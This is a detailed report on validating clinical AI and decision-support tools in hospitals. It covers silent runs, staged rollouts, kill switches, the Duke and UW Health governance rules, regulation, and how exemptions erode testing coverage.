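Response rates are also an incomplete measure of an alert's effect. Yang and colleagues point out that two hospitals can override the same share of recommendations with very different results if one overrides them mostly for low-risk patients and the other mostly for high-risk patients. And a treatment that matches the tool's advice doesn't show that the tool influenced the doctor, who may have chosen it independently.

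In a year-long study of an alert for cardiac arrest, clinicians reassessed or treated only 48.4% of the 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that 1.06% of the patients who were reassessed or treated had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. But the researchers grouped patients by whether clinicians responded, so a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond would have been counted in the comparison group. This makes responding look more effective than it was, so the response rate is more useful than the difference in cardiac arrests.

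Going live also changes the data, because an alert that helps prevent the event it predicted looks like a false alarm. If early treatment prevents a third of the events that the alerts correctly predict, a positive predictive value of 36% in the silent run falls to 24%, and a monitoring team could mistake this success for a decline in accuracy. Retraining the model on these records would be worse, because the model would learn that patients with alarming measurements often do well, without accounting for the treatment they received.

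### An alert followed into live use

RWJBarnabas studied its alerts in clinical practice. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* summarizes the study, which Thomas Nahass and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2026. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. When a patient's score reached the red tier, the system automatically notified the rapid response team.

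| High-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a rapid response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, which eases the common worry that alerts will fill scarce beds. The odds of death were 18% lower after adjusting for differences between patients. Without that adjustment, the reduction is about 24%, so differences between patients account for roughly a quarter of the apparent improvement.

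Adjustment can account only for differences that the hospitals measured. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the notifications drove the fall in deaths, but the study compared periods before and after the change, when other aspects of care may also have improved. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) more accurately describes the result as an association. The researchers credit a combination of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications, so the study can't show how much the score contributed. The mix of patients counted as high-risk may also have changed. If staff started measuring vital signs more often, they would catch more brief abnormalities, and less severely ill patients would reach the red tier, lowering its death rate even if nobody's care improved.

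Another study of the Epic Deterioration Index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a stronger design called regression discontinuity. It compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold on four units of one hospital. Escalations in care, including rapid response calls, fell by 10.4 percentage points, whereas rapid response calls in New Jersey rose by 12.2 points.

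These results don't contradict each other. On the four units, the alert prompted nurses and doctors to deal with the problem together themselves, whereas in New Jersey it triggered a call to the rapid response team. The score was much the same, and a silent run at either place could have produced similar accuracy figures without showing that rapid response calls would change in opposite directions.

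Patients whose alerts are hidden can also serve as a comparison group. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, researchers sent deterioration alerts on some units and generated but suppressed them on others. The study covered 2,740 patients on four units (Medical Xpress, 2024). Both groups were in the hospital during the same period, so improvements in care over time wouldn't explain a difference between them. But the assignment wasn't random, and with only four units, one unusually good team could account for a difference.

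The best evidence comes from randomizing many hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes one such trial, which tested a warning system based on nurses' documentation in about 60,000 admissions to 74 units. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with the system and 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

### Going live in stages

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends following the silent phase with a small workflow pilot and then a study of patients' outcomes with a comparison group from the same period. The pilot might show alerts to staff on one unit for a few weeks. It can test whether staff understand the alerts and whether the alerts reach the right person, and it can help explain how long staff take to respond and why they override alerts.

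If the pilot goes well, the hospital will have to switch the alerts on unit by unit, and it can learn much more by choosing the order at random. Units that are still waiting serve as the comparison group, and every unit eventually gets the alerts. This is a stepped-wedge trial, one of the designs that *Artificial Intelligence for Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prevention in Cardiac Surgery* recommends for testing whether a prediction tool improves outcomes. The waiting units can keep running the tool silently, so the hospital knows which of their patients would have triggered an alert. RWJBarnabas refined its system at one hospital and then rolled it out rapidly to ten more, without the comparison a stepped-wedge trial would have provided.

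Language-model agents that can place orders or edit records need an extra stage, a pilot with safeguards. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting the pilot only after the agents have met their success criteria. It also recommends limiting their permissions, having a person approve their actions, and having a tested way for staff to work without them.

Hospitals can't rely on complaints to find problems. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, notes that patients and families often spot safety problems early but rarely know that their care involves an AI tool. A gradual decline in the tool's performance is especially easy to miss because no single patient's case reveals it. The team therefore has to monitor the tool actively, and it can compare live alert counts with the forecast from the silent run. If the run predicted 35 alerts a week, the control limits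 for the weekly count would be about 17 and 53 (35 ± 3 × √35). A count outside that range in the first month suggests a fault or a change that the run didn't capture. At first, the team should check alerts every day, along with response times, override reasons and any harm that staff link to the tool.

The off switch has to exist before anyone needs it. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other hospital technology leaders now design it before launch. A usable plan answers four questions:

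- Who can switch the alerts off at 3:00 on a Sunday, without calling a meeting?
- Which events require it, such as a lost data feed, a score on the wrong patient, or twice the expected number of alerts?
- How will staff learn that the alerts have stopped?
- What will they do instead?

Switching the new alerts off becomes riskier with time, because nurses may stop calculating the old warning score by hand. If they have stopped, the ward will have less protection than it had before go-live. The hospital should practise switching the alerts off during the pilot, while staff still remember the old routine. It is usually best to hide the alerts and leave the software running, which returns the tool to silent mode and lets engineers watch the fault as it happens. If the software is slowing down the record system, the hospital has to shut it down completely.

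### The cost of waiting

Some alerts save lives, so delaying them for a silent run can harm patients. Besides the 74-unit trial, a randomized trial described in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* found a 17% lower rate of death when doctors received alerts based on electrocardiograms, though the confidence interval ran from a 1% to a 30% reduction. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the ethical problem that running a sepsis tool silently can mean withholding information that might have helped a patient.

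The 74-unit trial gives a rough idea of how much harm a delay could do. If a tool prevented one death for every 250 patients, a six-month delay on the unit with 200 admissions a month would lead to about five deaths that the tool would have prevented. Extending the run to two years, to narrow the margin of error from 10 points to 5, would lead to another 14.

However, those figures assume that the tool works as well as one that has already succeeded in a large trial. Suppose an untested tool has a one-in-five chance of being that good and otherwise does nothing. The expected loss then falls to about one life for the first six months and three for the next 18. The hospital has to weigh this loss against the chance that the tool is harmful, because it sends staff to the wrong patients or falsely reassures them about patients who need care. The first six months of silent running are usually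 worthwhile because they could expose a failure as complete as that of the Toronto kidney model. The next 18 months would mostly refine an estimate of sensitivity, and the hospital would learn more by switching the alerts on in stages, in a randomized order.

Hospitals can also shorten the wait without lowering the standard. They can train staff and prepare the pilot during the run, so a tool that passes can go live within days. Five units of the same size would collect 62 events in about five weeks, though each would still have to check its own data feed and completion rate. The plan can also allow the hospital to stop early if the tool has caught 11 or fewer of the first 20 events, which take about two months to collect. A tool with 80% sensitivity would do that badly only 1% of the time. Stopping early for success is riskier, because lucky starts are common and 20 events are too few to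 rule out a mediocre tool.

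## Who requires a silent run, and which tools may skip it

No national law in the United States or Australia, and no EU law, requires hospitals to run a decision support tool silently before go-live. Any such requirement usually comes from the hospital itself. Two American hospital groups, Duke Health in North Carolina and UW Health in Wisconsin, have published their rules, and both allow some tools to go live with less testing than others.

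| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires before go-live |
|---|---|---|
| Duke Health, standard path | Duke's own staff | A silent run |
| Duke Health, fast track | Duke's own staff | Some local testing |
| UW Health | UW Health's own staff | Some local testing |
| Coalition for Health AI checkpoints | Nobody, because they are voluntary | Neither |
| US device law | Software makers | Neither |
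| US certification of record systems | Makers of certified systems | Neither |
| EU law | Software makers and hospitals | Some checking of local data, but no silent run |
| Australian device law | Software suppliers | Neither |

### Duke Health's four phases

Duke set up an oversight committee for clinical algorithms in January 2021. According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, teams must register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including machine-learning models, rules that clinicians wrote by consensus and tools that follow published guidelines. The committee was overseeing 52 algorithms in 2022, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*.

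Registration does not test a tool, so a tool on the standard path then goes through four phases. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes these phases, and the checkpoint labels come from *Duke Health AI Journey* (Balu, 2024).

| Phase | What happens | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Model development or procurement | The team tests the model on past data | G0 |
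| Silent evaluation | The model runs in the hospital without sending alerts to clinical teams | G1 |
| Effectiveness evaluation | A small group of clinicians uses the tool, and the team compares it with existing practice | G2 |
| General deployment | The tool goes into wider use, with regular checks for declining performance | Gm, at regular intervals |

At each checkpoint, reviewers consider transparency, clinical value and safety, fairness, usability, and compliance with regulations. Duke's innovation institute has also drawn up a more specific template for other hospitals. In it, Hasan and Sendak (2024), in *Organizational Governance of AI*, list the evidence for each decision:

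1. Before the silent run, the team submits its performance targets, its results on past data, and its plans for connecting the tool and fitting it into clinical work.
2. Before clinicians see any output, it submits the results of the silent run, the alert threshold and the length of the quiet period after each alert.
3. Before the hospital commits to keeping the tool, it submits users' feedback, the tool's measured effects, and plans for monitoring and training.
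4. While the tool is in use, regular audits inform the decision to keep it or withdraw it.

The second set includes the threshold and the quiet period, so reviewers approve the alert that clinicians will receive rather than a model that someone configures later.

The template followed interviews with 12 people at an institution that had no such process. Staff there relied heavily on vendors, did little validation of their own and had no systematic way to decide whether a tool should go live. The institution also had no procedure for answering one clinician's question: "Performance dropped by 5%. What should we do?"

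### Duke's fast track

Duke also has a shorter route with three checkpoints. The published forms are drafts from May 2024, so the current requirements may differ.

For the first, Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), the team tests the tool on past data and reviews the charts of a small, representative group of patients. For a tool from outside Duke, the team can cite guidelines or studies from other hospitals but also needs a plan to validate the tool locally.

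The second, Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), comes before clinical use. The listed evidence includes results from prospective data, a brief validation on a small, representative group, and a brief assessment of data flow, quality and missing values. For tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared, the form lists results from a test environment, along with calibration data and settings, and a footnote specifies control data. At the third, Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), the team submits a monitoring report and another small validation.

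The main difference from the standard path is the lack of a dedicated phase for running the tool without alerts. A short silent run would supply the prospective data, but so would a pilot in which clinicians see the output. The forms also call all of this "potential" evidence, so reviewers can presumably ask for more or accept less.

A small validation is good at exposing some faults but nearly useless for others. Suppose the team reviews 50 patients, and 5% of patients have the condition. If a broken data feed affects everyone, the team will see it in the first few charts. If it affects one patient in 20, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one affected patient. But the sample will probably contain only two or three patients with the condition, and about one such sample in 13 will contain none. Even if the tool catches both of two cases, its true sensitivity could be as low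 as 16%. The sample is also far too small to compare accuracy between groups of patients. The fast-track forms list no separate evidence under fairness, although they mention fairness under clinical safety.

Test-environment results give a hospital even less information. A hospital can use control data to confirm that engineers installed the software correctly and that it gives the expected answer to a known case, but not to find out whether blood results arrive late on a busy night. The form doesn't make clear whether these results replace the small validation for FDA-cleared tools or add to it. If they replace it, a cleared tool could go live at Duke without being tested on any Duke patients.

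It is also unclear which tools qualify, because none of the three forms contains eligibility criteria. The forms have separate instructions for outside tools, FDA-cleared tools and rules based on clinical consensus, so some tools of each kind must be eligible. But an outsider can't tell whether the fast track is for a few simple calculators or for most of what Duke buys.

In a letter to *Nature Medicine*, which Duke Health's *Publications* summarizes, Michael Pencina and colleagues at Duke argue that tests at other hospitals cannot guarantee that a model is safe, reliable or useful. They want hospitals to validate models locally before deployment and repeatedly afterwards. The small validation on the fast track is at least a modest form of local validation, but a test on control data alone would not be.

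### UW Health's rule and its gaps

UW Health requires validation on data from its own live systems for both vendor models and those built by its staff. Clinicians must also compare the output with the outcome the model is supposed to predict. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) explains that a central committee considers each proposal and then appoints a smaller group to examine the tool. The group looks at sensitivity, positive predictive value, the number of alarms, fairness and cost.

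This rule covers whose data to use and doesn't necessarily require a silent run. A team could test the model on last year's records from the live system, which would not show whether the data arrive in time. Liao and colleagues do mention prospective validation as well as tests on past records, so some of the tools probably ran silently.

By August 2022, ten deployments and two retirements across nine applications had gone through the process. One more tool had been stopped because it performed too poorly to go live. This is a rare published example of a hospital rejecting a tool at that stage, although Liao and colleagues don't identify the tool or give its results.

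Tools already in use before the committee existed go through an abbreviated process. An AI component of an FDA-approved device may be exempt from the committee's oversight if the hospital can't modify it and its performance is already well known. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The committee also excludes models with no clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a patient will pay.

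The most awkward gap is unintentional, and it arises because vendors sometimes build a model into a larger product without marketing it as an algorithm. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about these models. For example, a hospital might buy a bed-management system and never learn that a predictive model produces its list of patients to move. The committee then can't test the model or record a decision to exempt it.

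### Voluntary standards

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry group that suggested the language-model targets described earlier, also publishes checklists for three checkpoints in a tool's development and use. They accompany its *Responsible AI Guide* (2025), which divides the process into stages that end with deployment and monitoring. Someone who knows the project fills in the checklist with evidence, and a separate reviewer assesses it. The example entries concern a model that predicts asthma attacks in children, with contributors from the Mayo Clinic. CHAI (2024) called the second checkpoint "Real-World Impact and Full Deployment Readiness".

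A hospital could easily use the results of a silent run as evidence in these checklists, but the checklists are voluntary. That could change if a more powerful organization adopted them. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* notes that CHAI developed its governance guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. If the Joint Commission made local testing a condition of accreditation, few hospitals could ignore it.

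Other voluntary frameworks cover the period around go-live unevenly. A May 2026 review, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, describes a comparison by Khan and colleagues of 25 frameworks for introducing clinical AI. Of these, 84% addressed planning and 60% addressed evaluation, but only 52% covered integration into clinical work and 24% covered improvement after deployment. A hospital that follows one of them may therefore have a careful plan for choosing a tool but little guidance on integrating it.

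### What the law requires

American device law governs the companies that make medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
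3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance dated January 29, 2026, which replaced a version from January 6. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the later version. The blog docnotes (2026) explains that, under the first condition, software is a device if it analyses images, waveforms or continuous sensor data, but may not be if it works from diagnoses or from laboratory results that clinicians have already interpreted.

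The penicillin warning would pass all four tests, because a doctor can see both the order and the allergy. The Toronto kidney model would fail the first, because it reads ultrasound images. A sepsis alert based on a neural network would probably fail the fourth. Its reasoning is hard to inspect, and the FDA considers clinicians making urgent decisions to have too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. The 2026 guidance is more lenient than its predecessor on some other tools. Under it, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

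None of this requires a silent run at each hospital. If a tool is a device, its maker has to satisfy the FDA, usually once for the whole country. If it isn't, the FDA doesn't review it, so the hospital has more reason to test it. The boundary is also unclear in practice. *Bridging the gap*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*, argues that hospitals know some of their decision support software falls under the device rules, but that ambiguous rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue.

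A separate federal program certifies electronic record systems, and the government added a criterion for decision support to it, which McDermott Will & Emery's *Understanding ONC's Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* discusses. The final version required makers of certified systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, such as how the developer tested them on outside data. That information could include a tool's accuracy on local data, which a silent run would measure, but the criterion did not require anyone to measure it. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements. Without them, hospitals would know less about a vendor's tests and have more reason to run their own.

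American anti-discrimination law comes slightly closer to requiring local checks. A rule that took effect in May 2025 requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. Comparing groups during a silent run would be a good way to do this, but the rule doesn't prescribe a method.

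EU law places most of the burden on the maker, who must produce clinical evidence before selling software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for organizations that use high-risk systems, which include much medical software. A hospital using such a system must monitor it and, as far as the hospital controls the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital would struggle to show that it had complied without examining live data from its local feed, but the Act doesn't require it to hide the system's output from clinicians while doing so.

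Hospitals in the EU that build a tool for their own use can avoid much of the device law if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. They must still meet the general safety and performance requirements and review their experience of clinical use. That review happens after go-live, when the alerts have already influenced care.

In 2021, Australia exempted some decision support software from its register of medical devices. To qualify, software must not directly process images or signals from other devices, must only provide or support recommendations to health professionals, and must not replace their judgment. Suppliers of exempt software still have to meet basic safety and performance principles and report serious problems. The exemption removes a review by the national regulator, but that review would not have tested the software in each hospital.

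### Reasons for skipping the run

Hospitals can make a reasonable case for excusing a tool from a silent run when it is low-risk, the vendor has already tested it, it has been in use for years, patients need it urgently, only a small part of it has changed, it falls outside the rule's scope, or a regulator has cleared it.

Low risk is the easiest reason to defend for skipping a silent run. Silent runs take engineers, reviewers and months of work, and a hospital that uses them on a reminder to record a patient's height has less left for a sepsis model. Deciding what counts as low risk is harder. CHAI's checklist draws on an international framework that classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software makes the decision, guides it or only informs it. Sepsis is a critical condition, so an alert that guides its treatment falls into the second-highest of four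 risk categories. If the vendor describes the same alert as information only, it drops to the second-lowest.

The framework also leaves out how many patients a tool affects. An error that harms one patient in 10,000 would harm 50 if the tool checked 500,000 prescriptions. A tool can do harm without giving medical advice, so Hasan and Sendak recommend full oversight for scheduling software that may limit access to care.

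A vendor can pool data from dozens of sites, so its evidence can be much more precise than anything a small hospital could collect. A hospital with two events a month would need more than two and a half years to observe 62 of them. But a pooled average can hide differences between hospitals as large as those in the published results for Epic's first sepsis model. A technical expert whom Hasan and Sendak interviewed complained that vendors present their performance figures so differently that the hospital has to do its own evaluation.

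Claims about fairness need particular care. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in medical algorithms. Most reported success, but all used past records and none had tested the method in live care. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* says that a vendor may supply documents and updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorizing the tool and should keep its own record of which version is running.

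Older tools have already been exposed to the problems of live use, and a silent run would hide alerts that staff may depend on. These are good reasons not to switch off every old alert on the day a new rule takes effect. Past use is weaker evidence that the alerts work, as the comparison of Epic's old sepsis model with its replacement showed. Rules for American medical laboratories offer a precedent for exempting older tools. Laboratories must verify most new tests before reporting patients' results, but not tests they were already using before April 24, 2003.

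Urgency is a strong reason to skip a silent run when the alternative is no help. In a new epidemic, a six-month silent run could outlast the first wave. But an emergency also makes failures more likely, because patients, wards and treatments all change at once, as St. Michael's Hospital found during its CHARTwatch run. A silent run also takes less time in an emergency. If ten patients deteriorate each day, the hospital will observe 62 events within a week. Urgency is therefore more often a reason to shorten the silent run than to skip it.

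If a strict rule required another six months of testing after every minor update, vendors and hospitals would put off fixing faults. But the size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In Toronto, the difference between two image formats made a model useless. Instead of repeating the silent run, the team can run stored cases through the old and new versions. If 1,000 randomly chosen cases give identical results, the rule of three suggests that the update changes the output in no more than about 0.3% of similar cases, and the earlier silent run is still good evidence. This check works for software changes but not for changes to the live data feed, because stored cases don't pass through the feed. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a reassessment in proportion to the change for both kinds.

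A committee also has to decide which tools need full oversight. Hasan and Sendak suggest registering every AI product, but giving only limited oversight to those used for billing, non-medical robots, clinical research or functions inside regulated hardware. This is sensible for a robot that delivers linen. Hardware is a harder case, because a deterioration score built into a bedside monitor affects patients in the same way as one in the record system, but would get less oversight because of where the software runs.

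### Prior clearance

For a cleared device, FDA staff have read technical documents that a hospital may never see, and few hospitals could match their expertise. Repeating that review at thousands of hospitals would be wasteful. This argument is strongest for UW Health's example of retinal photographs, in which fairly standard images are read by a fixed model that nobody at the hospital can change.

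Clearance usually doesn't establish that a device helps patients. Most devices reach the American market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which doesn't require a trial showing that patients do better. A study in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026 found that only three of 1,357 cleared devices (about 0.2%) had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

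Many of the other 1,354 will have passed tests of accuracy on past cases, and some may be very good, but that figure means a hospital can't treat clearance as proof of benefit. A silent run wouldn't prove benefit either, so on its own the *PLOS Digital Health* finding is a better argument for more trials than for more silent runs.

A cleared tool is worth running silently because the hospital connects it to its own data, chooses its settings and uses it on its own patients, and the FDA reviews none of that. The software may also have changed since the review. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, write that the FDA built its system for devices that stay the same. It can now approve a plan for future changes in advance, and the maker can then make them without another submission. This is a reasonable way to handle software, but a hospital can't assume the version it receives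 is the one originally tested.

Laboratory testing already divides this work between the FDA and the hospital. When a hospital laboratory buys an FDA-cleared blood test, it must usually show that it can match the maker's figures for accuracy and precision before it reports any patient's result, because a good test can give bad results on a badly adjusted machine. It must also check that the maker's normal range suits its own patients. Herman and Reece (2024), in *Lessons for local oversight of AI in medicine*, propose a similar system for AI decision support, with both federal and hospital-level oversight. They argue that current regulation isn't enough to ensure that these tools are safe, effective and fair at the bedside, but warn that the laboratory system's balance between safety and innovation is fragile.

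The comparison with laboratory testing supports a local check, but not necessarily a long one. A laboratory can verify a blood test in days using samples with known values. There are no equivalent samples for sepsis, so estimating a tool's sensitivity means waiting for patients to become ill.

### Why a good trial doesn't test the local data

A cleared tool may also have excellent trial evidence, like the warning system that reduced deaths in the 74-unit trial. The trial shows the tool can help patients when it receives the data the trial hospitals supplied. A new hospital has to build its own data connections, and the trial can't show whether those work.

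That warning system, for example, relies on nurses' documentation. At a hospital where nurses record observations less often, or enter them in a different part of the record, the same software would receive different data about equally sick patients. It might raise fewer alerts without any visible error.

The effect can be large even if most of the data arrive correctly. Suppose a tool caught 80% of deteriorating patients in its trial. A new hospital uses two laboratories, and the one that handles 40% of patients labels a key blood test with a code that the tool doesn't recognize. Without that result, the tool catches only 30% of cases. Its sensitivity at the new hospital would be:

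0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%

The trial was sound and the software is unchanged, but the tool now misses twice as many patients (40% instead of 20%). Another trial elsewhere, however large, wouldn't reveal the problem. Someone at the new hospital would have to compare the incoming data with the patients' charts.

Good trial evidence can still shorten the silent run considerably. A hospital that trusts the trial's estimate of accuracy doesn't need six months to measure it again, and can concentrate on checking for missing patients, blank fields and late outputs. On the unit with 200 admissions a month, a two-week silent run would cover about 92 patients. If a fault affected one patient in 20, there would be a 99% chance that the run included at least one affected patient, but staff would still have to check the records closely enough to notice.

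## How exemptions accumulate, and how to measure and limit them

### Compliance and coverage

A hospital can obey its own silent-run rule perfectly while its clinicians use many tools that nobody has tested. Two figures make the difference visible:

- Compliance rate = non-exempt tools that completed the silent run ÷ all non-exempt tools
- Coverage = live tools whose current version completed the silent run ÷ all live tools

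Suppose a hospital has 50 live tools. It exempted 20 from silent-mode validation and ran the other 30 silently before launch. Compliance among the non-exempt tools is 100% (30 of 30), but coverage of all live tools is 60% (30 of 50).

Exemptions can raise compliance without any more testing. If the hospital had tested only 25 of the 30 non-exempt tools, compliance would be 83% and coverage 50%. Exempting the five untested tools would raise compliance to 100% and leave coverage at 50%. A manager with a compliance target therefore has a reason to approve exemptions.

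Coverage can also fall for years without anyone changing the rule. In the next example, the hospital starts with 10 tested tools. Each year it adds 10 more, runs five silently and exempts the other five.

| Years since the rule began | Live tools | Tested | Exempt | Compliance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100% | 67% |
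| 3 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 100% | 63% |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100% | 60% |

Several narrow exemptions can together exempt a large share of tools. Suppose a rule has four exemption routes, for low-risk tools, older tools, minor updates and cleared devices, and each removes 10% of the tools left by the previous routes. That leaves 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, of tools subject to the rule, so 34% are exempt. If all seven of the reasons described earlier worked this way, 52% would be exempt. The people running each route could still honestly call its exemptions rare, because they would see only one tool in ten go through it.

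### Weighting by alerts, patients and sites

Counting every tool equally can be misleading, because one sepsis alert may interrupt nurses more often than 20 minor reminders combined. Here are the same 50 tools with invented alert counts:

| Group | Tools | Alerts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 30 | 3,000 |
| Exempt, high volume | 2 | 6,000 |
| Exempt, low volume | 18 | 1,000 |
| Total | 50 | 10,000 |

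The hospital has tested 60% of its tools, but those tools produce only 30% of its alerts. If it also tested the two exempt tools that produce the most alerts, the share of tools tested would rise to only 64%, but the share of alerts that come from tested tools would rise to 90%.

The result depends on what counts as an alert. Tuttle and colleagues found that version 2 of Epic's sepsis model, at a threshold of 25, was correct for 14.5% of the hospital stays it flagged. When they counted every high score separately, about 4% were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. For coverage, it makes sense to count the alerts that clinicians see after quiet periods are applied.

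Weighting coverage by alerts misses any rule that has stopped firing, because its weight is zero. The hospital should therefore also weight coverage by the number of patients each tool is supposed to check.

Hospital groups also cannot assume that a test at one hospital will hold at another. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in one network. The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. For version 2, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another.

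A group should therefore count each tool once for every hospital that uses it. A group that uses 50 tools at each of five hospitals has 250 installations. If it ran 30 tools silently at its main hospital only, coverage would be 12%. A short check of the data feed may be enough at the other four, but the group should report those checks separately from full silent runs.

### How exemptions build up

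The first exemption is usually easy to defend. A committee might exempt a reminder to record a patient's height from silent-mode validation, then a similar reminder to record weight. Next, the developer of a tool that uses weight to suggest a drug dose cites the weight reminder's exemption as a precedent. Each tool resembles the one before it, but a wrong dose can kill a patient. If every new exemption went to a tool 10% riskier than the riskiest one already exempt, the highest risk among exempt tools would more than double after eight decisions. To avoid this, the committee has to compare each tool with the written reason for the exemption instead of with the last tool it exempted.

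Temporary waivers tend to become permanent because clinicians come to rely on the tool. A hospital might switch on an alert during an epidemic and promise to test it later. By then, hiding the alert for six months could put patients at risk. Researchers who compared the two versions of Epic's sepsis model at four health systems write that silently testing both together would have been ideal, but wasn't feasible because the hospitals depended on the models for care. If a hospital grants five temporary waivers and closes two each year, it will have 15 open after five years.

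Updates reduce coverage without any new exemption. Suppose updates make one in five silent runs out of date each year, and nobody repeats them. After three years, only about 15 of the 30 runs still apply (0.8³ = 51%), so coverage has dropped from 60% to about 30%. The hospital will still report 100% compliance if it counts any tool that once completed a run.

Reviewers also run out of time. A committee that can supervise six silent runs a year but receives ten new tools will have eight tools waiting after two years, and the newest will wait more than a year for its turn. An exemption can clear a tool in one meeting. The number of tools is growing quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals in a 2025 national survey used AI. Hospitals that reported any uses had an average of 9.4 of the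 16 uses listed in the survey. Some uses were administrative, such as scheduling, but 54% of all hospitals used AI for clinical decision support. Generative AI was used by 77% of hospitals, and 61% used generative AI built into the record system. The previous year's figure of 32% seems to cover only these built-in tools, so their use appears to have nearly doubled in a year.

Published governance frameworks don't help much with the workload. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 of them in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*. All but one called for validation or evaluation, but 17 scored 3 or less out of 7 for implementability, which includes whether a framework sets out the resources it needs and the likely obstacles. UW Health's framework scored 6 and Duke's scored 2, but the scores rate published descriptions and don't show which hospital tests more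 of its tools. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* says that most frameworks suit large academic hospitals with specialist staff. A small hospital that adopts such a framework unchanged may be able to keep up only by granting exemptions.

The last mechanism makes all the others harder to notice. Suppose silent runs found serious faults in 6 of the 30 tested tools. If the 20 exempt tools fail at the same rate, four of them are faulty, but the hospital has no record of this because nobody tested them. Its records show faults in 20% of the tested tools and none of the exempt ones, which makes the committee's exemptions look well chosen. Incident reports won't necessarily reveal the faults, because when an alert fails to fire for a patient with sepsis, the case looks like any other that staff recognized late.

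### What hospital records and surveys show

No published study appears to have tracked exemptions from silent runs over time. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 but excluded unpublished and institutional reports, where a hospital committee's list of exemptions would be. Such a list may well exist, but nobody outside the hospital can use it.

The published committee records from Duke and UW Health don't give enough information to calculate what share of each hospital's tools was tested. Duke's count of 52 algorithms doesn't separate tested tools from exempt ones. Liao and colleagues don't say how many older tools went through UW Health's abbreviated process, and any count by the committee would omit the models it doesn't know about.

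Many hospitals may not be able to calculate it. *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* describes a survey of 182 hospital leaders that the market research firm Black Book ran in October and November 2025. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that only 29% of hospitals had enforced policies for listing and approving each model, and that 37% had incomplete records of data inputs and model versions. A hospital that doesn't know which version is running can't tell whether its silent run is out of date.

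Some tools never reach a committee. In a survey reported in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026), nearly three-quarters of health care organizations said they at least sometimes deployed AI without formal approval from the IT department. That figure may include organizations that did so only once, and the survey came from Imprivata, a security company with an interest in the problem. The survey covers all AI tools, so it doesn't measure how many clinical alerts bypass review.

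The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's technology survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these results for hospitals that used predictive models:

| What hospitals evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy, for some or a few models | 17% | 11% |
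| Bias, for all or most models | 44% | 57% |
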